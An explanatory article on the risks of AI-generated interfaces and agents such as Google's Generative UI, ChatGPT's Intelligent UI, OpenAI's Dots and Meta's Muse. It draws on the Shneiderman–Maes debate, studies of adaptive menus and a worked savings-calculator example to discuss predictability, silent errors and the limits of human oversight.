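# Risks of relying on interfaces and actions generated by AI agents

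## How software came to draw its own screens and act for its users

A generated interface is a screen, form or set of controls that an AI model creates for a single request, rather than one a designer fixed in advance. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software, such as clicking, buying, sending or deleting, to reach a goal its user set. Both have only recently become mass products. With either one, the person relying on the result usually has no practical way to inspect how it was produced, whether it is a mortgage calculator generated a minute ago or a refund request sent overnight.

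Ordinary software protects its users in several ways that are easy to overlook. The controls stay in the same place, so after a week with an email program people can find the "Send" button without reading its label. Pressing a control has a visible result, which can often be undone. The company that built the screen also tested it and shipped the same one to everybody, so a fault that affects one customer affects others too, and they complain. A bank's transfer form deserves trust mostly because thousands of customers have already used the same one, even though hardly any of them could read its code.

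A generated screen has no such history, because it may only ever be used once, by one person. With an agent, the user can state a goal and never see the screens the agent clicks through. Generated screens and agent actions often occur together, as when an agent draws a form to ask for travel dates and then books the flight. A faulty screen misleads a person into doing the wrong thing, while a faulty action changes an inbox or a bank balance without the person doing anything.

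### How much of the screen the model decides

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant what happens to their mortgage if interest rates rise. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* sorts the possible answers by how much freedom the model has to draw them on screen.

In the most restricted form, the model picks a component, which is a ready-made interface part such as a button, chart, slider or form field, and fills it in. The bank's designers built the repayment chart, and the model only chooses when to show it and supplies the figures. Google Cloud calls this "static" generation and rates it best for security and a consistent look, though it limits visual flexibility.

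Given more freedom, the model describes a whole layout, such as a heading with a slider for the interest rate below it and a chart tied to the slider below that. The description is structured data, typically in JSON format, and contains no program. The application reads it and displays each part using a catalogue, the list of components it allows a model to use, so the model can arrange the same components differently each time. Google's A2UI toolkit works this way.

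The model can also write the page's code itself. It may invent the slider, the chart and the formula connecting them, and no designer has seen any of them. Google Cloud describes this approach as the most flexible but warns that it carries a risk of cross-site scripting, an attack in which hostile code runs inside a page that the user trusts.

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generated a screen for each query. The system, built on Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, turned the query into a written specification, then into a map of the views a user might move between, with rules for what every click should do, and finally into working code. A language model then wrote a scoring scheme for that query and scored the candidate pages out of 100. The system kept regenerating until a page scored at least 90 or five rounds had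 passed.

Raters preferred the generated interface to a plain text answer from the same model in 84% of comparisons, and to one from GPT-4o in 69%. Both models are now outdated, so the percentages matter less than the seven qualities the raters judged, which included clarity, ease of learning, looks and satisfaction. None of the seven measured whether raters noticed a wrong number or a control that didn't do what its label said. The system also had a language model check the interface on the spot, whereas a company would normally do this checking with people before release.

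### Why the user cannot simply look

Users may be unable to inspect a generated screen's code because the product hides it, and most people could not read it anyway. Coming back later with a more expert friend does not help much either, since the same question may produce a different layout the next day.

This is also a nuisance for software makers. A standard way to test a website is to compare a new screenshot of each page with an approved one and flag any difference. Google Cloud warns that such tests fail more easily on interfaces that vary from one run to the next, and advises developers to check instead that the necessary parts are present and working, wherever they appear on the screen. That advice is sensible, but the resulting test is weaker, because it would pass a page on which "Cancel" and "Confirm" had swapped places.

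Agents are hard to oversee mostly because they produce so much, so quickly. Oversight here means that a person notices when an agent's work needs scrutiny, finds what is wrong and corrects it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects and the inputs it gives them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules, and its intermediate outputs. This material is dense, appears faster than anyone can review it, and sits in parts of the system that may change or disappear. A user may be unable to find out even why the agent changed its plan. Testing beforehand does not solve this either. People use agents so that they don't have to spell out the steps, which also means that nobody can list in advance every step an agent might take.

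Developers usually respond with the approval prompt, a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that this is as effective a safeguard as developers assume. Users who must approve one prompt after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Their position paper draws a fair amount of its evidence from chatbots, coding assistants and older kinds of automation, so how badly the problem affects someone with a personal shopping agent is still partly a guess.

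The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, writing about automated industrial processes, and called it the ironies of automation. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the more an automated system can do, the more its human operator loses the skill to run the process and the sense of what is happening in it, so the operator is least prepared when intervening matters most. People stay good at a job by doing it, and a machine that takes over the routine cases leaves them the rare and difficult ones without the practice that would have made those manageable.

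Automation complacency, a related weakness, is the tendency of people who supervise a usually reliable system to check it less than its failures warrant. It has little to do with laziness, since someone who has looked over forty correct results has reasonable grounds to expect the next one to be correct. They will then miss an error that looks like the correct results. Complacency requires no loss of skill and can set in within a single session, whereas skills take months or years to fade.

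### Shneiderman against Maes

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes (1997) debated before two conference audiences whether people should hand such work to software at all. Their debate covered most of the points on which people later disagreed.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. In this style of interface, the user points at visible objects, acts on them in small, reversible steps, and sees the result within about a tenth of a second. One of his demonstrations, FilmFinder, plotted films as dots by year and popularity. Users could drag a slider to remove films that were too long, and the titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained.

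Shneiderman's best argument was that people who understand the display and can predict what their actions will do are willing to take responsibility for the outcome, and that they lose this willingness if they lose the understanding. His second argument was about noticing unexpected patterns. His group had plotted 4,700 cases from Maryland's juvenile justice department by the age of each youth and the number of days until officials settled on a treatment plan. The researchers saw odd yellow lines across the plot and thought they were a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found that the youths all came from one county, had come in on the same day and faced the same drug charge, because they had been arrested in police raids. Shneiderman could not see how anybody would program an agent to look for a pattern that nobody had thought of.

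Maes, at the MIT Media Laboratory, used "software agent" to mean a program fitted to one person's habits and interests that takes the initiative, keeps running while its user does other things, and adapts as those interests change. She argued for agents because computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, every file on a computer was where its user had put it. By 1997 the screen showed a network that changed constantly and had no overall structure to visualize, the typical user had no training, and users had more and more to keep track of. She argued that when people have too much to handle, they need to delegate, and better controls do not help, just as she would not repair her own car engine however good the interface for doing it.

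Kasbah, one of her laboratory's systems, already did a small version of what agents do now. A student could tell it to sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at $12, going no lower than $9, and keeping the price high until near the deadline. The student's agent then negotiated with other people's agents.

By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than its title suggests. Maes held that agents complement good interfaces and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", as in a car engine that adjusts its fuel mixture while the pedal still does what the driver expects. Their remaining disagreement emerged when an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes replied that she had been working on tasks where errors do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to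 build agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman replied that control room operators who are unsure what the automation will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped.

Maes's restriction has held up better than any other part of the debate, but the industry has dropped it. A wrongly recommended web page wastes a few seconds, while agents that can send email and spend money can make much more serious errors. The argument for delegating therefore now has to cover tasks for which Maes did not make it. Shneiderman was wrong to count conversation in ordinary language among the failed ideas of interface design, since millions of people now give computers instructions that way. His complaint that agent researchers neglected supervision looks stronger. He told the audience that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include it as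 a topic.

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI's Dots are agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that the company launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them on 2 December to those paying $20. Keverenge reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) that each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the app. With permission, a Dot can fill in website logins from a password manager, but the user still approves every purchase.

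Some of the work starts without a request. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and begins a refund request once the user agrees. OpenAI has also begun to route tasks to different models to save computing power, Forlini writes, so two errands given to the same Dot may run on different models. In *Dots opens up* (2026), Ortiz describes a new activity view where users can watch the background work, stop it or redirect it.

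Meta's Muse also appeared in September 2026, in the United States, and is free for most uses. It can order groceries or call customer service for its user, as ABC News reported in *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can also fill in forms and negotiate. Users choose which apps to connect and how much access to give; for example, they can let Muse read email but not send it. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. A separate agent called Sentinel, running on the same cloud machine, has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Meta also promises users "a complete audit trail" of what Muse has done and what it plans to do.

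As the companies describe them, these protections are serious and partly provide what both debaters wanted in 1997. Approval prompts, activity views and audit trails protect users who read them carefully, but a complete record of an agent that works day and night will be long.

Within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data cited in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. More than 4 million used it weekly, so roughly a million people were using an agent in a given week without giving it any instructions. OpenAI now offers Dots worldwide, including in Britain and the European Economic Area. Meta has a strong commercial reason to push further, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps do, as Bell reports in *Mark Zuckerberg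 says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026).

Anyone who relies on a generated screen, or on an agent to act for them, needs to know whether they can predict what the software will do, whether they will notice its errors, whether they can find out afterwards what it did, and whether someone can be held responsible for the damage. Maes thought in 1997 that people should answer for their agents, as they do for any other software running on their behalf. That is easier to accept when users can predict what an agent will do, notice its errors and check what it did.

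## Google's Generative UI and ChatGPT's Intelligent UI

Google and OpenAI both offer generated interfaces to the public. Google's research system writes a complete web page, including the code, for each question, while ChatGPT assembles its replies from a library of ready-made components. In a test Google published, people compared its pages with other kinds of answer and liked the pages very much. The test did not measure whether anyone could rely on the pages.

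### How Google's system writes a page

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) announced on 18 November 2025 that Google was adding the technique to two products. One was the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, where an experiment called "dynamic view" has the model design and code an interactive page for each prompt. The other was AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, at first only for paying subscribers in the United States. A research paper with the same main title (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and reprints instructions from an early prototype. The products probably use different wording by now.

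Google's server sends the user's request to the model together with about 3,000 words of standing instructions, the date and, if the user shares it, the user's location. Before it writes any code, the model has to decide what kind of interactive application suits the request, plan and run web searches, list about twelve possible features, and drop the ones that are weak or that it could not verify. In one example from the instructions, a visitor to Singapore gives the name of a hotel and asks for a sightseeing run of up to 10 kilometres. The model should look up the hotel's coordinates and nearby sights, draw one to three routes on a map, and add controls for choosing between them.

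The model then writes the whole page as a single document. For each picture, it writes only a web address containing a short description, and the server either searches for a matching image or has an image model generate one. Google instructs the model to prefer real pictures for named people and generated ones for very famous landmarks. A convincing photograph of the Eiffel Tower on one of these pages may therefore be AI-generated.

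Small programs called post-processors then repair common faults. They insert the access keys that a map service requires, correct broken styling code, delete citations that the model has put in the middle of a program, and deal with icons that do not exist. One adds a script that detects and reports errors in the user's browser. The browser then displays the page as it stands. All this often takes a minute or two, although users can start on a partly finished page after about half that time.

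Google instructs the model to search the web before it makes claims about a person, place or organisation, classes invented information as "a critical failure", and bans dummy buttons. These rules are sensible, but the model may not follow them, and none of the post-processors that Leviathan and colleagues list checks whether it did. The search rule is also of little use for a formula that connects two sliders, because the model composes the formula itself. The model gets only general advice for this task, which is to take its time and think carefully through the logic.

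Another of the instructions may make faults harder to see. Google has the model wrap complicated calculations in code that catches any error and logs it to the browser's console, a developer panel that most users never open. This is good practice in web programming because it stops one fault from breaking the whole page, but it also means that a calculation can fail while the rest of the page looks fine.

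### How ChatGPT assembles a reply

OpenAI approached the same idea gradually. In March 2026 it added interactive explanations of mathematics and science to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026), 140 million people a week were already using ChatGPT for help with those subjects. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now explains math and physics with interactive visualizations* lists Ohm's law, trigonometric identities and compound interest among the topics. When a company offers a set list of topics, its staff can at least check the formula behind each one before release.

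Intelligent UI, which arrived with the GPT-6 models on 7 October 2026, has no such list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe replies that mix text with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and working tools such as calculators, bill splitters and games. ChatGPT automatically determines when a question calls for more than text. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, reports from OpenAI's press briefing that the model uses a library of components it was exposed to during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. Users can ask for an interactive version of any reply. According to OpenAI, they can also reduce the visual elements on the web with the "Layout and visuals" setting.

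GPT-6 may also begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools, then add findings without another prompt. This shortens the wait and does little harm when the answer is like an essay. But when the answer is an on-screen tool, someone may read a figure and leave before the model adds a finding that changes it.

At launch, GPT-6 Sol generated screens for subscribers on the main paid plans, and GPT-6 Luna generated them for users of the free and cheapest plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* already refers to a GPT-6.2 update. Two people who type the same question may therefore get calculators made by different models, as may one person who asks it before and after an update.

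A library of components is a safeguard against broken or hostile controls because the model does not have to invent controls such as sliders. It offers much less protection against errors in the rules behind those controls. One of OpenAI's demonstrations at the briefing was a plan for a lamb roast in which the user could change the number of guests and ChatGPT would recalculate the ingredients. Twice as many guests need about twice as much lamb and potatoes, but not twice the oven temperature, and the roasting time may hardly change if the cook buys two legs of lamb instead of one enormous one. The recipe could get any of this wrong even if the control worked perfectly. OpenAI does not say in its release notes whether the model writes such rules afresh for each reply or takes them ready-made from the library, which makes a considerable difference to how much testing they have had.

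### What Google's raters preferred

For their main test, Leviathan and colleagues took a random sample of 100 prompts from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and removed eight that were potentially nonsensical or sensitive. They collected answers to each of the remaining 92 in five formats: a website that a hired web developer made for the prompt, the page from Google's system, a normal chatbot reply with headings and bullet points (markdown), the top Google Search result, and plain text. Raters saw two formats side by side and chose the left one, the right one or "neutral". Two raters judged each result. The researchers repeated the test with 100 prompts they picked themselves, most of them requests for information.

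They calculated Elo scores, a rating method from chess, from these choices. Only the gap between two scores matters. On the usual scale, a format that is *d* points ahead of another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, so a 100-point lead should mean winning about 64% of them.

| Format | Elo, LMArena prompts | Elo, information prompts | Raters preferred Google's page to it, LMArena | Raters preferred Google's page to it, information |
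|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website by a human expert | 1800.3 | 1821.5 | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| Google's generated page | 1736.2 | 1727.3 | – | – |
| Chatbot reply in markdown | 1437.7 | 1385.5 | 82.8% | 90.5% |
| Top search result | 1352.2 | 1424.3 | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Plain text | 1173.7 | 1141.4 | 97.0% | 95.5% |

Generated pages lead markdown by 298.5 points on the LMArena prompts, which by the formula predicts a win rate of about 85%. Raters preferred the generated page in 82.8% of comparisons and the markdown reply in 13.9%. With about 184 judgments for each pair of formats, chance cannot explain a difference that large. Chen and colleagues, whose page-generating system also beat text answers, report an improvement of up to 72% in human preference. Two research groups with different systems have therefore found that most people prefer a generated page when they see it next to a block of text,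 and there is little reason to doubt this finding.

Leviathan and colleagues write that their generated pages are at least comparable with human experts' pages in 50% of cases. That figure adds the 35.3% of comparisons that the generated page won to the roughly 14.7% in which raters were neutral. On the information prompts, the same sum is 44.5%. The experts were 18 freelancers whom Google hired through Upwork for $100 to $130 a page. They spent three to five hours on each page, could use AI tools, and got no answers to their questions. A skilled team with a month and a real client would presumably have done better, but few people would hire even one freelancer to answer a passing question.

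The freelancers' contract required them to make sure that the page worked as intended before they submitted it, so someone had to open the page and try it. Google's system has no equivalent requirement.

Raters also preferred the generated page to the top search result, by 90% to 6.7% on the LMArena prompts. The comparison favoured the generated page because it was made for that exact prompt. But a website that ranks first in a search usually has a history of use that a generated page lacks, and a rater who chooses the more attractive of two pages has no reason to consider that history.

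### Errors that a browser can detect

Leviathan and colleagues also ran the system with older and newer versions of Gemini and counted output errors. On the LMArena prompts, 60% of results had errors with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 29% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0% with the three newer models, including Gemini 3. Preference scores also rose, from 1183.0 for the weakest model to 1706.7 for Gemini 3.

This is a large improvement, although its size depends heavily on the prompts. On the information prompts, the two oldest models had error rates of 1% and 0%. The researchers do not explain the difference. The LMArena prompts are probably the better guide to everyday use, because they are a random sample of what people typed, whereas the researchers chose the others by hand.

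A 0% error rate in a sample does not mean that errors never happen. If the test used one page for each of the 92 prompts and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Leviathan and colleagues write that errors "can occasionally occur", and they name faults in a page's HTML (content), CSS (styling) and JavaScript (behaviour). Such faults tend to be visible, such as a map that fails to load or a button that does nothing. In the 2025 announcement, they separately mention "occasional inaccuracies" in the results, but the paper gives no rate for these.

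One of the information prompts was "is 897 prime?". It is not, because 897 is 3 × 13 × 23. A generated page could give the wrong answer with an attractive animated number line and no coding errors. A rater who did not do the division might well prefer that page to a correct line of text, and the votes would not show that its answer was wrong. The other information prompts are mostly about history, travel, shopping and games, and none asks for a calculation about savings, loans or taxes.

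A similar difficulty arises in another of the paper's experiments, in which the researchers removed parts of their long instructions. The full version scored 1553.23, a minimal version that only explained how to obtain images and produce a valid page scored 1496.00, and a version without the "core philosophy" and its examples scored 1450.77. In the published prototype, the core philosophy includes the rules that make searches compulsory and ban dummy controls. Raters evidently liked the pages better with those rules. The evaluation did not measure whether the rules made the pages more accurate, which would have been more useful to know.

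### A savings calculator with two correct answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what $10,000 in savings will grow to. The chatbot draws a calculator with sliders for the interest rate and the number of years, and the user sets them to 5% and 30. If interest compounds once a year, the final balance is 10,000 × 1.05³⁰, or about $43,219.

The model may instead have adjusted the balance for inflation to show what the money will buy. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, they will be about 2.098 times as high in 30 years (1.025³⁰), so the balance would be worth about $20,605 in today's money. Many financial planners would call this the more helpful figure.

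Both answers are correct, but to different questions. The danger is that a calculator may show only one of them, under a label such as "Your savings", without mentioning inflation. A user who takes $43,219 for today's money will expect to be about twice as well off as they will be, and may save too little. A user who takes $20,605 for the future bank balance will think the account performs badly and might not open it. This is a silent defect, an error that people find only by looking for it because nothing visibly fails. Both sliders work, and a higher rate produces a bigger total in either version.

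There are other plausible formulas, and each of them also gives a calculator that appears to work:

| Formula behind the sliders | Shown at 5% for 30 years | Shown at 0% for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Interest added yearly | $43,219 | $10,000 |
| Interest added monthly | $44,677 | $10,000 |
| Simple interest, with no interest on interest | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Interest added yearly, then corrected for 2.5% inflation | $20,605 | $4,767 |
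| Inflation subtracted from the interest rate first | $20,976 | $4,679 |

The last formula is a common shortcut that treats 5% interest with 2.5% inflation as 2.5% real growth. The exact figure is about 2.44%, so the shortcut overstates the result by about $370 over 30 years. Simple interest is plainly wrong for an ordinary savings account, but its result of $25,000 falls between the two correct answers and looks reasonable.

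The right-hand column shows how to detect a hidden correction for inflation. At an interest rate of zero, $10,000 should remain $10,000, so a calculator that shows $4,767 must be making some other adjustment. An interactive tool has this advantage over a written answer, as Shneiderman would have recognised. But the test works only for users who suspect that something is wrong and know which value to try. It also can't detect a calculator that uses simple instead of compound interest, because both give $10,000 at 0%. To find that error, the user has to try other values, such as 5% over two years, which would give $11,000 instead of $11,025.

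A written answer also has the advantage that a chatbot explaining a calculation in sentences will usually mention any correction for inflation, because the correction is one of the steps. In a calculator, that step is in code the user does not see. The model can print "in today's money" under the total, and a good designer would insist on it. Google's published instructions cover fonts, images and background music in detail, but they do not specifically tell the model to state the assumptions behind a calculation.

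Current models can certainly calculate compound interest, and the 60% error rate of an old, small model does not indicate how often GPT-6 or the newest Gemini gets a formula wrong. But better arithmetic does not help a model determine what the user meant. A developer could catch this defect before the page appears by testing each new calculator on a few inputs with known results, but would first have to decide which results to expect. A bank that offers all its customers the same savings calculator makes that decision once and prints it beside the total, while a system that generates a new calculator for each question has to make it every time.

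The people most likely to use these tools are also badly placed to catch their mistakes. According to Wheatley, OpenAI's product manager Aarush Selvan told reporters that Intelligent UI was meant to make "learning complex topics easier". Google's showcase includes an arithmetic game for a five-year-old and a page about fractals with a calculator for their dimension, a number that describes how intricate a shape is. For the Koch snowflake, the right value is log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26. A calculator with the fraction upside down would show 0.79. A mathematician would see at once that a curve cannot have a dimension below 1, but someone using the page to learn about fractals might not.

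Chen and colleagues warned that generated interfaces could make users overconfident. A polished page used to be modest evidence of careful work because polish took time and cost money. Google's freelancers needed several hours and more than $100 for each of their pages. Google instructs its model to give every page "a polished, professional look and feel", and the system does this in a minute or two whether or not the formula underneath is right. Readers who still treat good design as a sign of careful work will therefore trust the pages too much. The size of this effect is uncertain because Google's raters chose the page they preferred and did not report how much they believed it.

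### One page, seen once

The raters looked at pages that Google had generated beforehand, and the researchers left generation time out of the comparison. They also did not ask raters to come back the next day and use the same tool again. This hardly matters for an explanation of fractals, which few people need twice. But someone who checks their savings every month benefits from being able to predict what a control will do and where it will be next time, and a rating after one look cannot measure that.

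The evaluation did not compare repeated runs of one prompt either. A simple test would be to request the same savings calculator fifty times and count how many versions correct for inflation. If all fifty used the same formula, a user could at least learn what to expect. If forty-five used one formula and five used another, each page would still look as good, but a user who got $43,219 in March and $20,605 in April could reasonably think they had lost money.

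Google's server adds the date and possibly the user's location to the instructions, so the model receives a slightly different request on different days, and possibly in different cities, even when the user types the same words. The prototype's instructions also forbid the page to store anything in the browser, which is good for privacy but means that a calculator cannot keep last month's settings. When the user asks for a change, such as a third slider for monthly deposits, the model must modify the existing page rather than start again. But it does this by writing out the whole page again, so it could in principle change the formula while adding the slider.

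Google can make its generated pages look alike. Leviathan and colleagues replaced the short passage on style in their instructions with more detailed ones, called "Classic" and "Wizard Green", and the model kept to the chosen style across different pages, including the colours, fonts, icons and generated pictures. But a consistent style does not keep the interest-rate slider in the same place from one month to the next, so a returning user may have to look for it again.

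## Adaptive menus and the cost of a layout that changes

The small nuisance of having to find a slider again can add up, because people press the same few controls hundreds of times a week. Long before language models could generate interfaces, researchers measured the effect of rearranging controls by studying adaptive menus, which change according to the user's previous choices. These experiments are still the best direct test of whether unpredictability harms users, because researchers timed people as they used the same controls repeatedly.

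### Menus that rearrange themselves

Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, had 63 people complete 24 tasks with a menu-driven program. For 12 of the tasks, the menu items stayed in a fixed order. For the other 12, the program kept moving the most frequently chosen items to the top. People who started with the moving menus were significantly slower on their first set of tasks than people who started with the fixed ones. In the second set, the type of menu made no difference to speed, but 81% of participants preferred the fixed menus overall.

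The fixed menus were in alphabetical order, so people could find items they had never used. Sorting by frequency removed that advantage before anyone had used the program enough for the new order to help much. This may explain the slow start, but 24 tasks are too few to show how well people would do after a month.

*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) reports a longer and more realistic test. The researchers turned the menu choices from 20 weeks of an office assistant's Microsoft Word use into sequences of 200 selections, each covering about four weeks. They also renamed all the menus and items, because the 27 student participants might already have known Word. For example, "New" in the File menu became "Paris" in a menu of cities.

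Each student went through a sequence of selections twice with each of three menus. All three menus had space for four favoured items above a dividing line. In the static menu, these items never changed. In the adaptive menu, software picked them from the student's frequent and recent choices, and could change one after any selection. In the adaptable menu, students picked the items themselves during a break between the two rounds.

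In the second round, the students needed 306.5 seconds on average with the static menu, 318.8 with the adaptable one and 331.6 with the adaptive one. Each selection therefore took about an eighth of a second longer with the adaptive menu than with the static one. The students made about seven errors per round with every menu.

The static menu was better than any a real company could ship, because the researchers knew in advance which items the students would need and put those above the line. In the first round, the adaptable menu had nothing above the line yet, so it worked like the plain Word menu. It took 410.7 seconds, compared with 354.2 for the adaptive menu. The adaptive menu was therefore slower than an ideal fixed layout but faster than an ordinary one, though it had the advantage of starting with the same four ideal items as the static menu.

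The students' preferences did not match their speed. Only 4 of the 27 liked the static menu best, while 8 chose the adaptive menu and 15 the adaptable one. This is a reason for caution about generated interfaces, where most of the evidence is about preferences. The 22 students who customised the adaptable menu were as fast with it as with the ideal static one, so letting people arrange things themselves can work well. But the students spent an average of 142 seconds customising, which the round times do not include.

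### Copying a button instead of moving it

*Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) compared two ways of bringing useful buttons closer. One version of Word copied them to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. Another moved them from pop-up menus to the main toolbar, shifting the neighbouring buttons to make room. In theory, moving should have saved more clicks. In a timed test with eight experienced users, however, only copying made people clearly faster than they were with ordinary Word. Moving gave a marginal gain, though eight people are too few to separate the two versions reliably. In another test, 26 people did realistic tasks such as completing a flowchart, and they liked the copying version best. Some complained of feeling disoriented when buttons vanished from the pop-up menus.

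Gajos and colleagues also offered an explanation for why earlier studies disagreed. An adaptive menu in a 1985 experiment succeeded even though it restructured itself drastically, but it was a directory with over a thousand entries, too many for anyone to have learned their positions. Menus much like Findlater and McGrenere's also did well in a 1994 study, but they changed at most once per session. People seem to tolerate layout changes that are rare or that affect a layout they hadn't learned.

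None of this separates unpredictability from inaccuracy. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) varied the two independently. Sixty times per round, each of the 23 participants saw a picture of a button and had to find and click that button in a modified version of Word. Every target was in a pop-up menu, but an extra toolbar in the top right corner held copies of eight buttons. In some rounds, these were the eight the participant had used most recently, a rule that most participants worked out. In others, they changed at random. The researchers also arranged for the toolbar to contain the right button 50% of the time in some rounds and 70% in others.

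| | Random, 50% right | Random, 70% right | Most recent, 50% right | Most recent, 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a round, in seconds | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Used the copy when it was there | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Felt in control (out of 7) | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| Found it frustrating (out of 7) | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| Knew when the toolbar would help (out of 7) | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |

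Better accuracy saved about 20 seconds a round, while predictability had no significant effect on speed or on how often people used the toolbar. People were faster with a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time than with a predictable one that was right 50% of the time, and they found it more useful and less frustrating. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and use, and said they were wrong.

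Participants worked just as fast with an unpredictable toolbar as with a predictable one, provided the two were equally accurate. This counts against the simplest worry about generated interfaces, that people work badly with software they cannot predict. Predictability did raise participants' sense of control by about a point on the seven-point scale, roughly as much as better accuracy did.

But the original buttons never moved, and at most one button on the extra toolbar changed per click. Anyone who disliked the toolbar could ignore it and use the original buttons. The experiment therefore tested an unpredictable shortcut within a stable layout, whereas a page that a model writes afresh has no stable layout to fall back on.

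In the interviews afterwards, people often assumed that the random toolbar was meant to guess what they needed. A user who finds a generated page rearranged may also assume that the new order has a purpose, and that a figure at the top is the most important.

### When a prediction is worth checking

When a predicted shortcut is wrong, the fallback matters because the user must still reach the item in its learned place. Suppose checking the shortcut takes *c* seconds, the prediction is right with probability *p*, and reaching the item in its learned place takes *s* seconds. The user always spends *c*, and also spends *s* when the prediction is wrong, so the average time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*s*. Without the shortcut, the user spends *s*, so the shortcut saves time on average whenever *c* < *ps*.

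If, for illustration, *c* is 0.6 seconds and *s* is 1.5 seconds, the prediction must be right more than 40% of the time to save time. The user saves 0.15 seconds per click at 50% accuracy and 0.45 seconds at 70%. That difference of 0.3 seconds is close to the one Gajos and colleagues measured, which was 20 seconds over 50 timed clicks, or 0.4 seconds per click. The value of *s* is realistic because the students in Findlater and McGrenere's study averaged 1.53 seconds per selection with the static menu.

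Now suppose the software redraws the whole layout around its prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the user has to search an unfamiliar screen, which might take 4 seconds. A practised user would have needed only 1.5 seconds on the unchanged screen, so redrawing saves time on average only if 0.6 + (1 − *p*) × 4 < 1.5, which means *p* must exceed 77.5%. Simply replacing 1.5 with 4 in the formula would give a threshold of 15%, which is too low because it assumes the user would also take 4 seconds on the unchanged screen.

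| Who is using the screen | Time without any prediction | Time when the prediction is wrong | Prediction pays if right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised user, old layout stays | 1.5 s | 2.1 s | 40% of the time |
| Practised user, whole layout redrawn | 1.5 s | 4.6 s | 77.5% of the time |
| First-time user | 4 s | 4.6 s | 15% of the time |

Predictions that were right 70% of the time helped in the 2008 experiment, but the same accuracy would slow a practised user down if the rest of the screen changed as well. The 4 seconds would shrink with practice if the new layout then stayed the same, but the user never gets that practice if the software redraws the screen at every visit. Almost any sensible prediction helps a first-time user, who hasn't yet learned where anything is.

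The formula leaves out clicks on the wrong control. If one click in a hundred lands where a button used to be, and each slip takes a minute to repair, the slips add an average of 0.6 seconds per click, more than a 70% prediction saves. Findlater and McGrenere found no such increase in errors, but their students were reading each target off the screen, and a wrong choice led only to a red cross and another try. Some mistakes, such as a misdirected bank transfer, take longer to correct than the minute assumed here.

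### What people want from generated controls

In more recent work on interfaces that models design, *ALIGNUI* (Liu, Sra and Xiao, 2026) lists three things that a user may want from a control: predictability, efficiency and "explorability". Predictability means getting results without unexpected outcomes, and explorability means the freedom to try many possibilities. In a preliminary study, ten people compared controls for editing a photograph. Seven chose preset buttons as the most predictable way to adjust its lightness, but nine chose a slider as the best way to explore, so the most predictable control is not always the one that people want.

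Liu and colleagues then collected 720 such preferences from 50 people and gave them to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to guide its choice of controls. New participants mostly preferred the guided choices to those the model made alone. The paper reports 72 of these participants in the abstract but 78 in the description of recruitment, where the breakdown by gender also adds up to 78. With either number, the result shows that designers can make what generated controls do more predictable by asking users first, but it doesn't address where those controls will appear next time.

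The researchers also had GPT-4o choose controls ten times, without the preference data, for the same task of adjusting an image's tint efficiently. It chose preset buttons eight times and a slider twice. Newer models may be more consistent, but a user who gets buttons on most days and a slider on others cannot form a habit with either.

In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 people who had tried two systems for generating interfaces, and some valued consistency. In DuetUI, the user and an agent build the screen together, step by step. The user might drag "find accommodation" ahead of "plan daily itinerary", and the agent continues from there. One participant praised DuetUI for producing much the same interface each time, and called another tool completely random. A second participant said it would be "quite unnerving" to find a different interface every time they opened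 their phone.

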